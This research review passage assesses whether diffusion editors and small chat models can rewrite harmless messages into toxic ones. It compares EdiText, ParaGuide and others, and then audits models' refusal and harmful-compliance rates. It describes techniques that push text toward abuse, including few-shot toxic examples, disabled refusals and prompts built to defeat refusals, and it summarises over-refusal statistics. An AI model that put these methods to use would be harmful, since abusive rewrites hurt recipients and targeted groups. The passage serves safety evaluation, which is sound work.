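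The example about thanking someone comes from a second version of EdiText, which also takes as input the question that the reply answers. At step 175, this version reached an OpenAI score of 0.247, more than double the original version's 0.103, but its SacreBLEU score was lower, at 30.2. Linear interpolation between the original version's results at steps 175 and 200 gives an OpenAI score of about 0.22 at the same SacreBLEU. Adding the question made the rewrites more toxic at a given noise level, but it only slightly improved the trade-off between toxicity and retention.

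### Why ParaGuide did worse

Horvitz, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *ParaGuide*, divided the work between several models. One model paraphrases the passage, which removes much of its style. A diffusion model then rebuilds the text from random noise, using the paraphrase as a guide. At each step, a classifier adjusts the scores of the candidate words:

new scores = old scores + λ × gradient of log p(attribute | text)

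The gradient is the direction in which the probability of the wanted attribute rises fastest. Horvitz and colleagues make the adjustments weakest at the beginning, when the text is mostly gibberish, and at the end, when a strong adjustment can ruin the grammar. Users can target a new attribute by switching to another classifier that handles text in the same way. For the toxicity test, Lee and colleagues retrained ParaGuide on the Implicit Toxicity data and used a public toxicity classifier.

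ParaGuide's OpenAI score peaked at 0.285, where its SacreBLEU had fallen to 2.7. Its middle setting kept about as much of the wording as EdiText did at step 200, but its OpenAI score was 0.163 against EdiText's 0.553. The gap was smaller on Perspective, at 0.267 against 0.385. Word overlap penalizes an editor that begins by paraphrasing, but EdiText also scored higher at a nearly equal BERTScore. ParaGuide's middle setting had a BERTScore of 0.896, while EdiText's finer method reached an OpenAI score of 0.474 with a BERTScore of 0.894. Given the courteous reply, ParaGuide returned a slightly garbled but still polite version at every strength.

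Part of the explanation may be a flaw that Kim and Do (2025) describe in *Don't Let It Fade*. When a classifier guides a diffusion model, it can push a word towards the wanted attribute at one step, but the model can overwrite that word at the next, for example by changing "love" to "hate". When the model overwrote most of the words with the greatest influence on the classifier, the classifier's confidence in the wanted attribute often fell by more than 10%, compared with 3 to 4% on average.

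Kim and Do reduced the problem by limiting later changes to those words. Their system produced the requested sentiment 95% of the time, compared with 71% for an earlier diffusion model of the same type and size. They tested it on sentiment and on reducing toxicity, but not on adding toxicity. ParaGuide's low scores are weak evidence that classifier guidance is unsuited to adding toxicity, since a later system of this kind might do considerably better.

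### Sentiment and the human ratings

Lee and colleagues also edited emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal messages became public during a US government investigation. They trained a separate version of EdiText on 76,551 emails that a classifier had labelled as positive or negative. The test emails were no longer than 50 tokens. The table shows the results of making positive emails negative.

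| Method and setting | BERTScore | Share that a classifier labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| EdiText, noise at step 175 | 0.926 | 61% |
| EdiText, noise at step 200 | 0.881 | 79% |
| EdiText, noise at step 225 | 0.843 | 86% |
| EdiText finer method, switch at step 25 | 0.900 | 73% |
| ParaGuide, λ = 200 | 0.887 | 60% |
| ParaGuide, λ = 1,000 | 0.849 | 69% |
| ParaGuide, λ = 10,000 | 0.820 | 73% |

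Unlike toxicity, sentiment was about equally easy to change in either direction. At step 200, EdiText made 79% of positive emails negative and 77% of negative emails positive. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because there is no result for unedited emails. One classifier labelled the emails, and another, trained on film reviews, scored the rewrites. The two may have labelled some emails differently even before editing, which would inflate the 61% at step 175 in particular.

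Horvitz and colleagues found the same trade-off in their own tests on Enron emails. When they raised λ from 200 to 10,000, the share of positive emails that became negative rose from 51% to 74%, but similarity of meaning fell from 0.40 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. They measured similarity by whether the original and edited emails imply each other, so even a perfect change of sentiment should lower it. But emails that they made positive still scored 0.20 at the higher setting, so changing the sentiment doesn't have to lower similarity as far as 0.06.

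People judged only the sentiment edits. Lee and colleagues collected 208 responses from 52 participants, who rated on a five-point scale how well each negative rewrite preserved the content of the original email. EdiText averaged 2.78, just below the middle of the scale. Qwen averaged 2.54, Mix-and-Match (an older editor that also uses a classifier) averaged 2.47, and ParaGuide averaged 1.46.

EdiText's rating of 2.78 is for step 175, its mildest noise setting for sentiment, where its BERTScore was 0.926, so a high BERTScore can go with only moderate approval from readers. The comparison with ParaGuide is also lopsided, because participants saw ParaGuide's output at its strongest setting. At λ = 200, ParaGuide changed sentiment about as often as EdiText did at step 175 (60% against 61%), with a much higher BERTScore than at the setting participants saw. EdiText's lead over Qwen is small enough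 that the reported margins of error overlap.

### How far the toxicity result reaches

The toxicity test covers short English replies. Longer passages may be harder to edit because the encoder represents every passage with 2,048 numbers, however long it is.

No human readers checked the toxic rewrites, so the evidence that they were hostile comes entirely from automatic scores. In one sample, the finer method, with the switch at step 200, turned the courteous reply into a confused call for violence against Muslims, whom the original doesn't mention. The sentence is plainly hateful, but the name of the group alone could have raised its score. Edits like this also introduce a new target instead of making the original point more hostile.

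Many of the published samples make little sense. One advises people to consider "all the damn chemical information" before making a decision, and another suggests draining drugs to reach a decision. Lee and colleagues measured retention and toxicity but not fluency. When Kim and Do tested the underlying text generator on a detoxification task, its perplexity was 296, more than twice that of any other system in their comparison. The generator wrote new text in that test, whereas an edit that keeps some of a person's own sentences should read more naturally. Even so, anyone who wanted a believable hostile version of a message would probably have to generate several and choose one.

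### Newer diffusion editors

No other diffusion editor from 2025 or 2026 appears to have published results for toxification. Diandaru, Elshabrawy and colleagues (2026), in *TimpaTeks*, describe an editor that would need no toxic training examples if it worked for toxicity. A language model computes the probability of each word in the passage twice, once after a neutral instruction and once after an instruction that describes the wanted attribute:

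change = log p(word | target instruction) − log p(word | neutral instruction)

The editor blanks out words that an instruction makes less likely, choosing them at random but favouring those whose probability falls most. LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, then fills the gaps and leaves the other words unchanged. For example, in a positive film review, an instruction to write as a mean critic makes "amazing" and "best" less likely, so the editor replaces them.

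Diandaru and colleagues tested sentiment in both directions, changes from cats to dogs and back, and explanations for different audiences. The standard version of their method succeeded on 81.5% of the cat and dog texts. For sentiment, it was much less successful than instructing LLaDA to rewrite the whole review. They caution that the method may be poorly suited to edits that add or reorganise text. This could make insults harder to produce, since even replacing "Thank you" with "Shame on you" adds a word. LLaDA-8B-Instruct is also instruction-tuned, and nobody has tested whether it would fill the gaps with abuse.

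Avrahami and Nachmani (2026), in *ILRR*, come closer, since toxicity is one of the attributes they steer towards. However, their "reference" is an example text whose tone the model copies while it writes something new. At each denoising step, they add noise to the example, run it through the model alongside the new text, and shift the new text's activations towards those of the example:

h_new becomes h_new + α × (average of h_example − average of h_new)

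Here h is the activations, α is the steering strength, and each average covers a few neighbouring words. The averaging is meant to keep the example's general tone and blur its exact wording. The method needs no further training, and a single example can be much shorter than the text it steers. Across the experiments, it produced the wanted attribute 10 to 60 percentage points more often than competing methods. These results are about imitating an example's tone, because the method has no existing passage to preserve.

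## Small models asked to rewrite or imitate

Most people who wanted to make a message hostile would paste it into a chat model and ask, rather than train an editor first. Lee and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model from Alibaba that is small enough, at about 0.5 billion parameters, to run on an ordinary laptop. They gave it the 1,000 non-toxic replies from the EdiText experiment and told it to edit each one in a toxic manner. In a second run, they told it to do so as much as possible.

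Neither request worked. The rewrites averaged 0.002 on OpenAI's moderation score in the first run and 0.000 in the second, compared with 0.001 for the unedited replies. The Perspective score rose from 0.000 to 0.040 and 0.037, but this probably reflects rewording, since EdiText's mildest edits scored 0.041 on Perspective and were hardly toxic by OpenAI's measure. Qwen did reword replies. Its SacreBLEU in the first run was 32.1, so it kept slightly less of the original wording than EdiText did at step 175.

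The same model did much better when Lee and colleagues asked it to change the sentiment of Enron emails. They also tested changes in formality. The table shows how often a classifier found the requested attribute in Qwen's rewrites.

| Requested change | Standard request | "As much as possible" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to negative | 72% | 76% |
| Negative to positive | 60% | 65% |
| Informal to formal | 77% | 81% |
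| Formal to informal | 19% | 24% |

Qwen, a very small model, came close to the purpose-built editor EdiText when simply asked to make positive emails negative. EdiText at step 200 made 79% of the emails negative, and the two had almost the same BERTScore (0.881 for EdiText and 0.879 for Qwen). The earlier caution about EdiText's sentiment figures also applies to Qwen's. Even so, Qwen could make most of the emails negative, while in the toxicity task it could not make the replies abusive.

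### Refusal, inability or a softened request

The near-zero toxicity scores could mean that Qwen refused, lacked the skill or softened the request, perhaps by writing something blunter than the original but still civil. Lee and colleagues did not count refusals or print any of Qwen's toxic rewrites, so their paper does not show which of these happened.

Researchers often don't distinguish between a model that has been trained to refuse to write toxic text and one that is unable to write it. *ToxiGAN* (2026), for example, reports "reluctance or failure" by GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to generate explicitly toxic samples. The difference matters because rewording the request may get past a refusal, but a missing skill limits every user.

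Retention scores can help distinguish refusals, which are harmless but unlike the original, from unchanged copies, which are very similar to it but still toxic. Moskovskiy, Sushko and colleagues (2025), in *SynthDetoxM*, had nine open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters detoxify comments in German, French, Spanish and Russian. They had to filter out refusals even though the task was beneficial, and they guarded against models that copied the toxic comment unchanged.

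In toxification, copies and refusals both score as harmless, so only their similarity to the original text distinguishes them. An average over many texts can hide that difference. Qwen's toxic rewrites had an average similarity (BERTScore) of 0.920, and EdiText's unrelated rants averaged 0.848. If refusals score about the same as the rants, a set of half refusals and half exact copies would average 0.924. A set of polite paraphrases could easily average about 0.92 as well.

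Qwen's apparent success at detoxification is open to the same doubt. It reduced the average OpenAI score of toxic replies from 0.810 to 0.347, but any refusal to rewrite a toxic reply would also have lowered that average.

The best clue is the formality test, where Qwen succeeded in making only 19% of emails less formal, even though the request is harmless and gives a model no obvious reason to refuse. Mix-and-Match succeeded on 65% to 70% and EdiText on up to 96%, so the task was feasible. Qwen was far better at making informal emails formal. It seems to tend towards tidy, courteous prose whatever the request, which would weaken a toxic rewrite even without a refusal. The sentiment results are compatible with this, because an email can deliver bad news and still be courteous. Refusal may well have played a part, but this tendency could explain the result without it.

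Models with no refusal training can fail in a similar way. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 1B, which had no instruction tuning. When they used a prompt to control toxicity, the output was toxic in only 0.5% of the cases where it should have been. They call this an "avoidance-style collapse", but a base model has not been trained to avoid toxic text. They then raised the scores of candidate words typical of toxic text, much as DExperts does but with word counts instead of helper models. The success rate rose to 38%, so the base model could write toxic text that the prompt had failed to produce.

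Their prompted models were also poor at a harmless rewriting task. When asked to adapt a text to one of three reading levels, the 8-billion-parameter model hit the right level 37% of the time and the 1-billion-parameter model 29%, compared with about 33% for guessing. These results show that a model can get a low toxicity score without any safety training, but they do not establish what happened with Qwen, because base models are worse at following instructions than instruction-tuned models like Qwen.

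Somewhat larger instruction-tuned models do refuse when the request is blunt. *TriEval* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku all declined to write a message telling someone they were worthless. Llama's and Mistral's refusals each received a toxicity score of 0.05. A polite rewrite could score as low, so the refusals can be identified only by reading the replies. *TriEval* concludes that such refusals are standard regardless of model size. Four models are weak evidence for that, especially since the three open-weight ones all had at least 7 billion parameters. The models were also asked to write a new message rather than rewrite an existing passage.

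### Writing new toxic text from a few examples

Some of the same models readily produce toxic text when the request includes examples. The clearest early evidence is *ToxiLab* (2024), which tested whether open-weight models could write training data for toxicity detectors. The models are now old, but the study is still useful because it compared several on the same task. Each prompt described the kind of text wanted, included a few samples and asked for a list of new ones.

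| Model | Success with political content | Success with hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | at least 85% | at least 85% |
| Vicuna-13B | at least 70% | at least 85% |
| LLaMA-13B | at least 85% | at most 10% |
| LLaMA-7B | at least 65% | at most 10% |
| Falcon-7B | at least 60% | at most 30% |
| BLOOM-7B | at least 60% | at most 10% |
| Gemma-7B | at least 50% | refused |

The success rate is the share of generated samples that were valid examples of the requested category, and the researchers set a minimum of 60%. They report the rates only as upper or lower bounds. Human annotators also approved the quality of some of the output, but for hate speech they approved only Mistral's and Vicuna's. None of this measures how severe the hate was, so a mild but unmistakable example could count as much as a vicious one.

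The comparison with political content helps to show whether LLaMA-13B refused to write hate speech or lacked the ability. The model could produce a list of usable political samples at least 85% of the time, so it could follow the format and imitate examples, and its failure with hate speech must have a narrower cause. Vicuna, a LLaMA model that its developers trained further on ChatGPT conversations shared by users, succeeded with hate speech at least 85% of the time. The two 13-billion-parameter models share much of their initial training, so differences in later training are the most likely explanation, and refusal fits better than a lack of skill.

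*ToxiLab* also attributes BLOOM's failure to safety training. That is doubtful, because standard BLOOM is a base model that was not trained to refuse. Its result may have more in common with those of the base Llama models that An and colleagues tested.

The prompted samples were often repetitive and blunt. Across test runs, 6% to 13% of the hateful samples were duplicates, compared with 1% to 5% of the harmless ones. The researchers therefore fine-tuned Mistral and Vicuna on 3,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless texts, and reported the results for Mistral, which performed better.

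They did not repeat the success-rate test after this training. Instead, they trained a small classifier on the generated samples and measured how well it detected real harmful content, using F1. This score combines the share of harmful texts the classifier catches with the share of the texts it flags that are harmful, and has a maximum of 1.

For hate speech, samples from the prompted Mistral gave an F1 of 0.608, against 0.628 for samples from GPT-4. Fine-tuning on hate speech alone lowered Mistral's F1 slightly, to 0.590 at best, while fine-tuning on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual texts raised it to 0.672. The mixture helped more for sexual content, raising F1 from 0.534 to 0.835. Fine-tuning therefore made the samples more useful to a detector in some categories, but this does not directly show that the model's output became more abusive or that the model refused less.

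Fine-tuned models still made odd mistakes. Some output was random characters or the same insult three times in a row. One sample read, "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite." The researchers list this error as "unintended politeness", and it is a clear case of a softened request. A count of refusals might miss it, and a toxicity classifier would probably give it a low score.

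A model can also comply fully without writing anything hateful. In *PersonaHate*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for short monologues in which a described character gives a view of one of 34 identity groups. Half the prompts asked for a positive view and half for a negative one. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 99.2% of the prompts, but only 18.7% of its monologues were rated hateful by at least four of six automated judges. Even if all the hateful monologues came from prompts for a negative view, they would make up only about 37% of the responses to those prompts.

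The other four open-weight models, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters, complied with 67% to 90% of the prompts, but 15% to 18% of their monologues were hateful. A high compliance rate is therefore a poor estimate of how much hate a model writes. The judges were fairly reliable, matching the majority human label on 87% of the 400 texts that Zhang and colleagues had people label.

### Imitating the tone of existing text

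*ToxiLab*'s prompts specified the kind of text to produce. Examples can have a similar effect without a request for toxicity, because language models tend to match the tone of the text before them. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) reports that toxic prompts led Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 to toxic output with a probability above 98%, while non-toxic prompts mostly led to non-toxic output. Toxification is therefore harder than continuing a hostile text, because the passage to be rewritten is harmless and the model tends to match its tone. Toxic examples in the prompt counteract this tendency, which may partly explain why Mistral, which was given such examples, produced much more toxic text than Qwen, which was not. The two models also differ greatly in size, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the examples.

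*Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) gives a better comparison, because it tested the same models with and without examples. The models replied to social media posts in the manner of particular users. Without examples of a user's writing, all the models wrote few toxic replies. With 30 of the user's tweets in the prompt, toxic replies became more common. For nearly all the models, more than half of the replies tended to be more toxic than the user's median tweet.

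Thirty tweets is very little text for this field, and the method required no training. But the replies were new messages, so the model had no passage to preserve. The effect also depended on the user, since a courteous person's tweets would contain little toxicity to exaggerate.

Small models do not imitate hostility very accurately. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025), nine open-weight models, eight of them with 4 to 8 billion parameters, wrote one-sentence replies in the style of real users of X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier distinguished the models' replies from human ones at least 85% of the time. The toxicity score was among the most important features for telling them apart, for nearly every model on all three platforms.

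This ranking shows that toxicity helped to distinguish the two groups, but not whether the models wrote too much of it or too little. They may have overshot, or they may have drifted towards courtesy, as Qwen seemed to. Pagan and colleagues also found that instruction-tuned models were worse than base models at passing for human. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model they included for comparison was no better than the smaller ones. Adding examples of a user's style helped a little, but after further optimisation the classifier was still right 70% to 80% of the time.

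The classifier's ability to recognise machine-written text offers limited protection to a person who receives a hostile reply, because the classifier learned from thousands of labelled examples and the recipient sees only one sentence.

### Toxic rewrites from larger models

Two studies did ask models to rewrite existing sentences, although most of the models were at or above the upper size limit for "small" here. To find the attention heads responsible for toxicity, *CausalDetox* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) needed pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences with the same meaning. The researchers first tried LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, but both often refused to write toxic paraphrases. Vicuna-13B was much more reliable, giving valid toxic paraphrases for 88.4% of 6,514 sentences from ToxiGen and 99.57% of 14,200 sentences from another collection of implicit hate. *ToxiLab* found the same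 difference between the LLaMA models and Vicuna, but on a task other than rewriting.

Those percentages overstate how well Vicuna can make harmless text toxic. A paraphrase counted as valid unless it was blank, irrelevant or nonsensical, whether or not it was toxic. Half of the source sentences from outside ToxiGen were already toxic, as were 2,767 of those from ToxiGen. Wang and colleagues checked a random sample of early output by hand, but do not report how toxic the paraphrases were or how much of the original meaning they kept.

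Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, came closer to a pure test of toxification. They used Llama 3, Qwen3 and Cogito v1 models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, and disabled refusals so that unwillingness could not explain a poor result. The models wrote toxic versions of negative film reviews and of the neutral half of ParaDetox. ParaDetox pairs toxic comments with polite rewrites by people, so each neutral sentence already had a human-written toxic version.

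Pletenev and colleagues judged the results indirectly. They trained a separate model to detoxify text, using the machine-made toxic sentences as input and the original texts as the desired output. They then tested it on real toxic comments. If the synthetic toxicity resembled the real thing, this detoxifier should do as well as one trained on human data. Their joint score combines three measures, each between 0 and 1: whether the output is non-toxic, how similar it is to the input and how fluent it is. The usual formula multiplies the three for each sentence and averages the products:

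J = average of (non-toxicity × similarity × fluency)

The detoxifier trained on human data scored 0.889, 0.634 and 0.865 on these measures, with a joint score of 0.481. The table shows the joint scores of the others.

| Model that wrote the toxic text | From neutral comments | From negative film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.434 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3, listed as 72 billion | 0.451 | 0.362 |
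| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.428 | 0.349 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.455 | 0.338 |
| Cogito v1, 8 billion | 0.459 | 0.334 |

Every detoxifier trained on synthetic data did worse than the one trained on human data, by 0.022 to 0.159. One of the 8-billion-parameter models produced the best synthetic data, so a larger model was not necessary. The loss was at most 0.053 when the synthetic data was made from neutral comments, but much larger when it was made from film reviews. Pletenev and colleagues suggest that adding toxicity to text that is already negative often distorts its meaning. The difference in subject matter may also have contributed, since detoxifiers trained on film reviews were tested on online comments.

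### A narrow vocabulary of insults

Pletenev and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to what they call a lexical diversity gap, in which the models overused a few insults. The human data contained 390 different insults, and the synthetic sets had 293 to 386. Qwen3 32B used one swear word 15,413 times, while the most common one in the human data appeared 6,080 times.

The repetition does not explain the scores very well. Cogito's neutral-comment set had only 310 different insults but gave the best synthetic result, while Qwen3 32B's film-review set had 386, almost as many as the human data, and gave one of the worst. Qwen3 32B's neutral-comment data came second despite its heavy use of one swear word. Llama 3 8B was not clearly more repetitive than people. Its most common toxic word accounted for 41% of the uses of its top five, compared with 42% in the human data and 56% for Qwen3 32B.

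Another comparison used GPT-4.1 to choose between the outputs of detoxifiers trained on human data and those trained on synthetic data. Excluding ties, it picked the output of the detoxifier trained on human data 51% to 62% of the time, so at least one synthetic dataset was nearly as good by this measure.

All these results concern the quality of toxic text as training data. A detoxifier needs varied examples because it will have to handle many kinds of insult, and it learns little from 15,000 uses of the same word after the first few hundred. But an insult the model has used thousands of times can hurt the recipient of an abusive message just as much, because that person does not see the other messages in the dataset. The repetition would matter to someone who received many messages from the same model, but sustained abuse in the same words can still do harm. Repetition might help a platform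 detect the messages, because a simple word filter easily catches common swear words.

The study also does not show how hostile the individual rewrites were. The models had been told to add profanity, which is not always hostile. One published rewrite inserts a swear word into a promise to vote for someone, making the sentence coarser but still friendly. Neither a count of insults nor the joint score of a detoxifier several steps later would show this.

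### The missing test of current small models

No study published in 2026 appears to have asked a current small instruction-tuned model to make harmless passages hostile and reported both toxicity and retention. Wang and colleagues came closest, but they tested models from 2023 and 2024 and gave no refusal rates for the two smaller ones. An and colleagues tested base models. Zhang and colleagues and *TriEval* asked for new text, again mostly from models released in 2024. Small models have improved considerably since Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct came out, so its failure is weak evidence about its successors. A newer model could be more capable of the edit because it follows instructions better, but it could also refuse more often because of better safety training.

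A useful test would include a harmless edit of similar difficulty, such as making the same passages informal. If a model could make the passages informal but not hostile, lack of editing skill would be an unlikely explanation. Researchers would also need to read the output, not only score it, to sort the failures into refusals, copies and softened rewrites. Running the base version of each model with the same few examples would help show how much of any difference came from instruction tuning.

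## Audits of refusal and compliance across open models

Several research teams have given many models hateful or otherwise harmful prompts and counted how often the models complied. In most of these tests, the model answers a question, reacts to a statement or writes something new, rather than rewriting a text whose content it must preserve. The results are therefore evidence of whether a model will produce harmful text, but only indirect evidence of whether it would make a given passage hostile.

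Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, ran the largest of these audits. They tested 21 instruction-tuned open-weight models on four benchmarks and collected over 7.1 million responses. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, judged whether each response was a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. They then calculated two rates:

over-refusal rate = refusals of benign prompts ÷ all benign prompts

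harmful compliance rate = unsafe responses to toxic prompts ÷ all toxic prompts

If a model engages with a toxic prompt but argues against it, the response counts as safe compliance and raises neither rate.

The table shows some results on two of the benchmarks. OR-Bench consists mostly of harmless prompts that sound risky, plus a small set of toxic ones. ToxiGen consists of remarks about identity groups, about half of which are toxic.

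| Model | Over-refusal, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, OR-Bench | Harmful compliance, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% | 0.01% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.17% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% | 0.05% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.04% | 13.79% | 0.02% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% | 0.22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.13% | 15.69% | 0.01% |
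| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% | 4.22% |

OR-Bench has only 655 toxic prompts, so Qwen2.5-7B's unsafe response rate of 0.16% is about one response, and Llama-3-8B's 0.30% is about two. That difference is too small to be meaningful. DeepSeek-R1-7B, by contrast, gave nearly 200 unsafe responses.

DeepSeek-R1-7B's 29.71% rate on OR-Bench is a poor estimate of how often it would write hateful text, because only 12% of the benchmark concerns hate and harassment. The rest covers subjects such as privacy, deception and violence. On ToxiGen, where all the toxic prompts concern identity groups, the model's rate was 0.22%. But that figure doesn't measure how the model responds to requests for abuse either, because ToxiGen consists largely of statements, which a model can answer by disagreeing.

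### Refusing harmless prompts and complying with harmful ones

The correlation between the two rates on OR-Bench was −0.032. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts essentially does not predict how it responds to harmful ones.

This conclusion is too strong, because it depends heavily on Airavata-7B, an Indian model that over-refused more than three times as often as any other and still complied with many toxic prompts. Without Airavata, the correlation in the published figures is about −0.4. Six other models refused more than 7% of the benign prompts, and none of them complied with more than 2.4% of the toxic ones. Harmful compliance varied much more among models that rarely refused benign prompts, from 0% for Qwen2.5-32B to 29.71% for DeepSeek-R1-7B. A low refusal rate on benign prompts is therefore less informative about harmful compliance than a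 high one.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found one way the two rates can diverge. They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests with safe answers. In one version, each safe answer began with a stock refusal and then explained the problem, while in another it gave only the explanation.

Llama-3.1-8B trained on the full answers complied with about 40% of harmless questions that resembled harmful ones. Training it on the explanations alone raised the rate to 71% on one test set and 60% on another. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench, a standard test set, and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct, a similar one.

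Training seems to tie the stock refusals to particular words. When Kim and Kim used them only in answers to training requests containing the word "money", compliance with harmless questions about money fell from 60% to 36%. Compliance with questions containing other risky words, such as "kill" and "steal", hardly changed. A model can thus refuse many harmless requests because of their wording, and these refusals have little to do with how it handles harmful requests.

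### Training, family and size

Al Hasan and Biswas also report that behaviour is more stable within a family of models than between families. The three generations of 7-billion-parameter Qwen models they tested had similar over-refusal rates on ToxiGen (3.24%, 2.67% and 3.32%). The Llama models varied more. Al Hasan and Biswas cite an increase from 6.62% for Llama-2-7B to 8.61% for Llama-3.1-8B, but Llama-3-8B, released between them, had a rate of 17.08%. The differences between the two families were also not statistically significant (p = 0.07 for over-refusal and 0.14 for harmful compliance).

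The model families look less stable on OR-Bench, so a model's family is only a rough guide to its behavior. Harmful compliance fell from 4.30% for Qwen-1.5-7B to 0.16% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3.3-70B complied with 4.36% of the toxic prompts, compared with 0.46% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Two models built from Qwen2.5-32B provide better evidence that training matters more than size. DeepSeek made its 32-billion-parameter R1 model by further training Qwen2.5-32B on the output of a much larger model. That model complied with 15.69% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts, while Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B complied with none. The two models have the same size and origin, so the difference must come from their later training.

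Kim and Kim make a similar comparison for Mistral. Mistral's own instruction-tuned model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, complied with 69% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 78% of those in MaliciousInstruct. The base version complied with 1% and 0% after Kim and Kim trained it using the full refusals.

In a repeat of the experiment, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-72B received the same training, and none complied with more than 5% of the requests in either set. Gemma-2-2B was thus about as easy to train to refuse as the two models more than 30 times its size.

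Finished models also show no clear relationship between size and refusal. *LJ-Bench* (Tseng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 630 questions about 76 types of crime. Among the open-weight models, the most resistant to prompts designed to defeat refusals were Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2B, the smallest model in the test. Gemma-2B refused between 62.9% and 92.4% of the requests, depending on the type of prompt. The most susceptible included Mistral-7B-Instruct and a DeepSeek model with 67 billion parameters. When Gemma-2B did comply, its answers were about as specific as those of larger models, so its refusals weren't simply due to a lack of ability.

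### Uneven protection of different groups

A model may refuse hateful prompts about one group more often than similar prompts about another. Raw refusal rates can exaggerate this difference if a larger share of the benchmark's prompts about one group is toxic. Suppose a model treats two groups alike, refusing 30% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones about each. If 60% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 40% of those about the other are, the raw refusal rates will be 22% and 18%.

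Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by giving every group the same mixture of toxic and benign prompts:

adjusted rate = (refusal rate on toxic prompts about the group × overall share of toxic prompts) + (refusal rate on benign prompts about the group × overall share of benign prompts)

In the example, the adjusted rate is 20% for both groups if half of all prompts are toxic. The correction made little difference in practice, changing Llama-3-8B's refusal rate by at most 1.16 percentage points for any group on ToxiGen.

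Refusal rates still differed widely between groups on harmless prompts alone. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32% of the harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.61% overall. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a statement of pride in being Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Al Hasan and Biswas also conclude that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their detailed figures support this only for Airavata-7B. That model gave unsafe responses to 8.99% of the toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, while its next-highest rate for any group was 5.66%. Its rate for physical disabilities was 3.95%, slightly below its overall average. No disability group had the highest rate outright in any other model. DeepSeek-R1-7B's two lowest rates were for mental and physical disabilities,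 and its highest was for Jewish people, at 0.59%.

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied the same problem with requests for new hostile text, such as essays and dialogues. They inserted the names of 41 groups into 800 otherwise identical requests and sent them to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Among religious groups, all three models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Of the nationalities, Mexicans were among the three most refused targets in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least refused. They did not include disability, so their results cannot settle that question.

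Their findings do suggest a problem with applying these audits to toxification. If naming a group helps trigger a refusal, a polite message that names no group lacks that trigger. A model might still refuse because it is told to make the message toxic, but refusal rates for hateful prompts could overestimate how often it would refuse.

### Requests for hateful text

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring how readily models write hateful text when asked. It used six short prompts about each of 34 identity groups, three asking for something negative about the group and three for something positive or neutral. Each model received every prompt three times on its own and six times with added text meant to defeat refusals, giving 1,836 responses per model. Three of the researchers labelled the responses by hand.

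*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the procedure with the same six models and three newer ones. GPT-5-mini did most of the labelling this time. The figures below combine results from plain prompts and prompts meant to defeat refusals.

| Model | Hateful responses, 2025 | Hateful responses, 2026 | Refusals, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 | 1,043 |
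| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 | 1,137 |
| Vicuna-7B | 703 | 874 | 201 |
| Baichuan2-7B | 677 | 873 | 111 |
| Dolly2-7B | 551 | 857 | 8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 310 | 742 | 24 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | not tested | 1,253 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | not tested | 0 | 1,520 |
| GPT-5-nano | not tested | 0 | 1,521 |

Mistral-7B-Instruct refused only six times. It gave 1,253 hateful responses, but only 918 of the prompts were for negative text, so at least 335 of those responses followed requests for something positive or neutral. The added text probably caused most of these, so the total is a poor guide to how Mistral responds to ordinary requests.

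gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and GPT-5-nano, a small closed one, wrote nothing hateful. They answered 316 and 315 prompts respectively, close to the 306 plain prompts that asked for something positive or neutral. They may have answered nearly all of those and refused almost everything else.

With plain prompts alone, which are more relevant to ordinary use, 734 of the nine models' 5,508 responses were hateful, or about 13%. None of these came from gpt-oss-20b, GPT-5-nano or GPT-4, and the share for the other six models was 20%. If every hateful response came from a prompt asking for something negative, those six complied with about 40% of such prompts.

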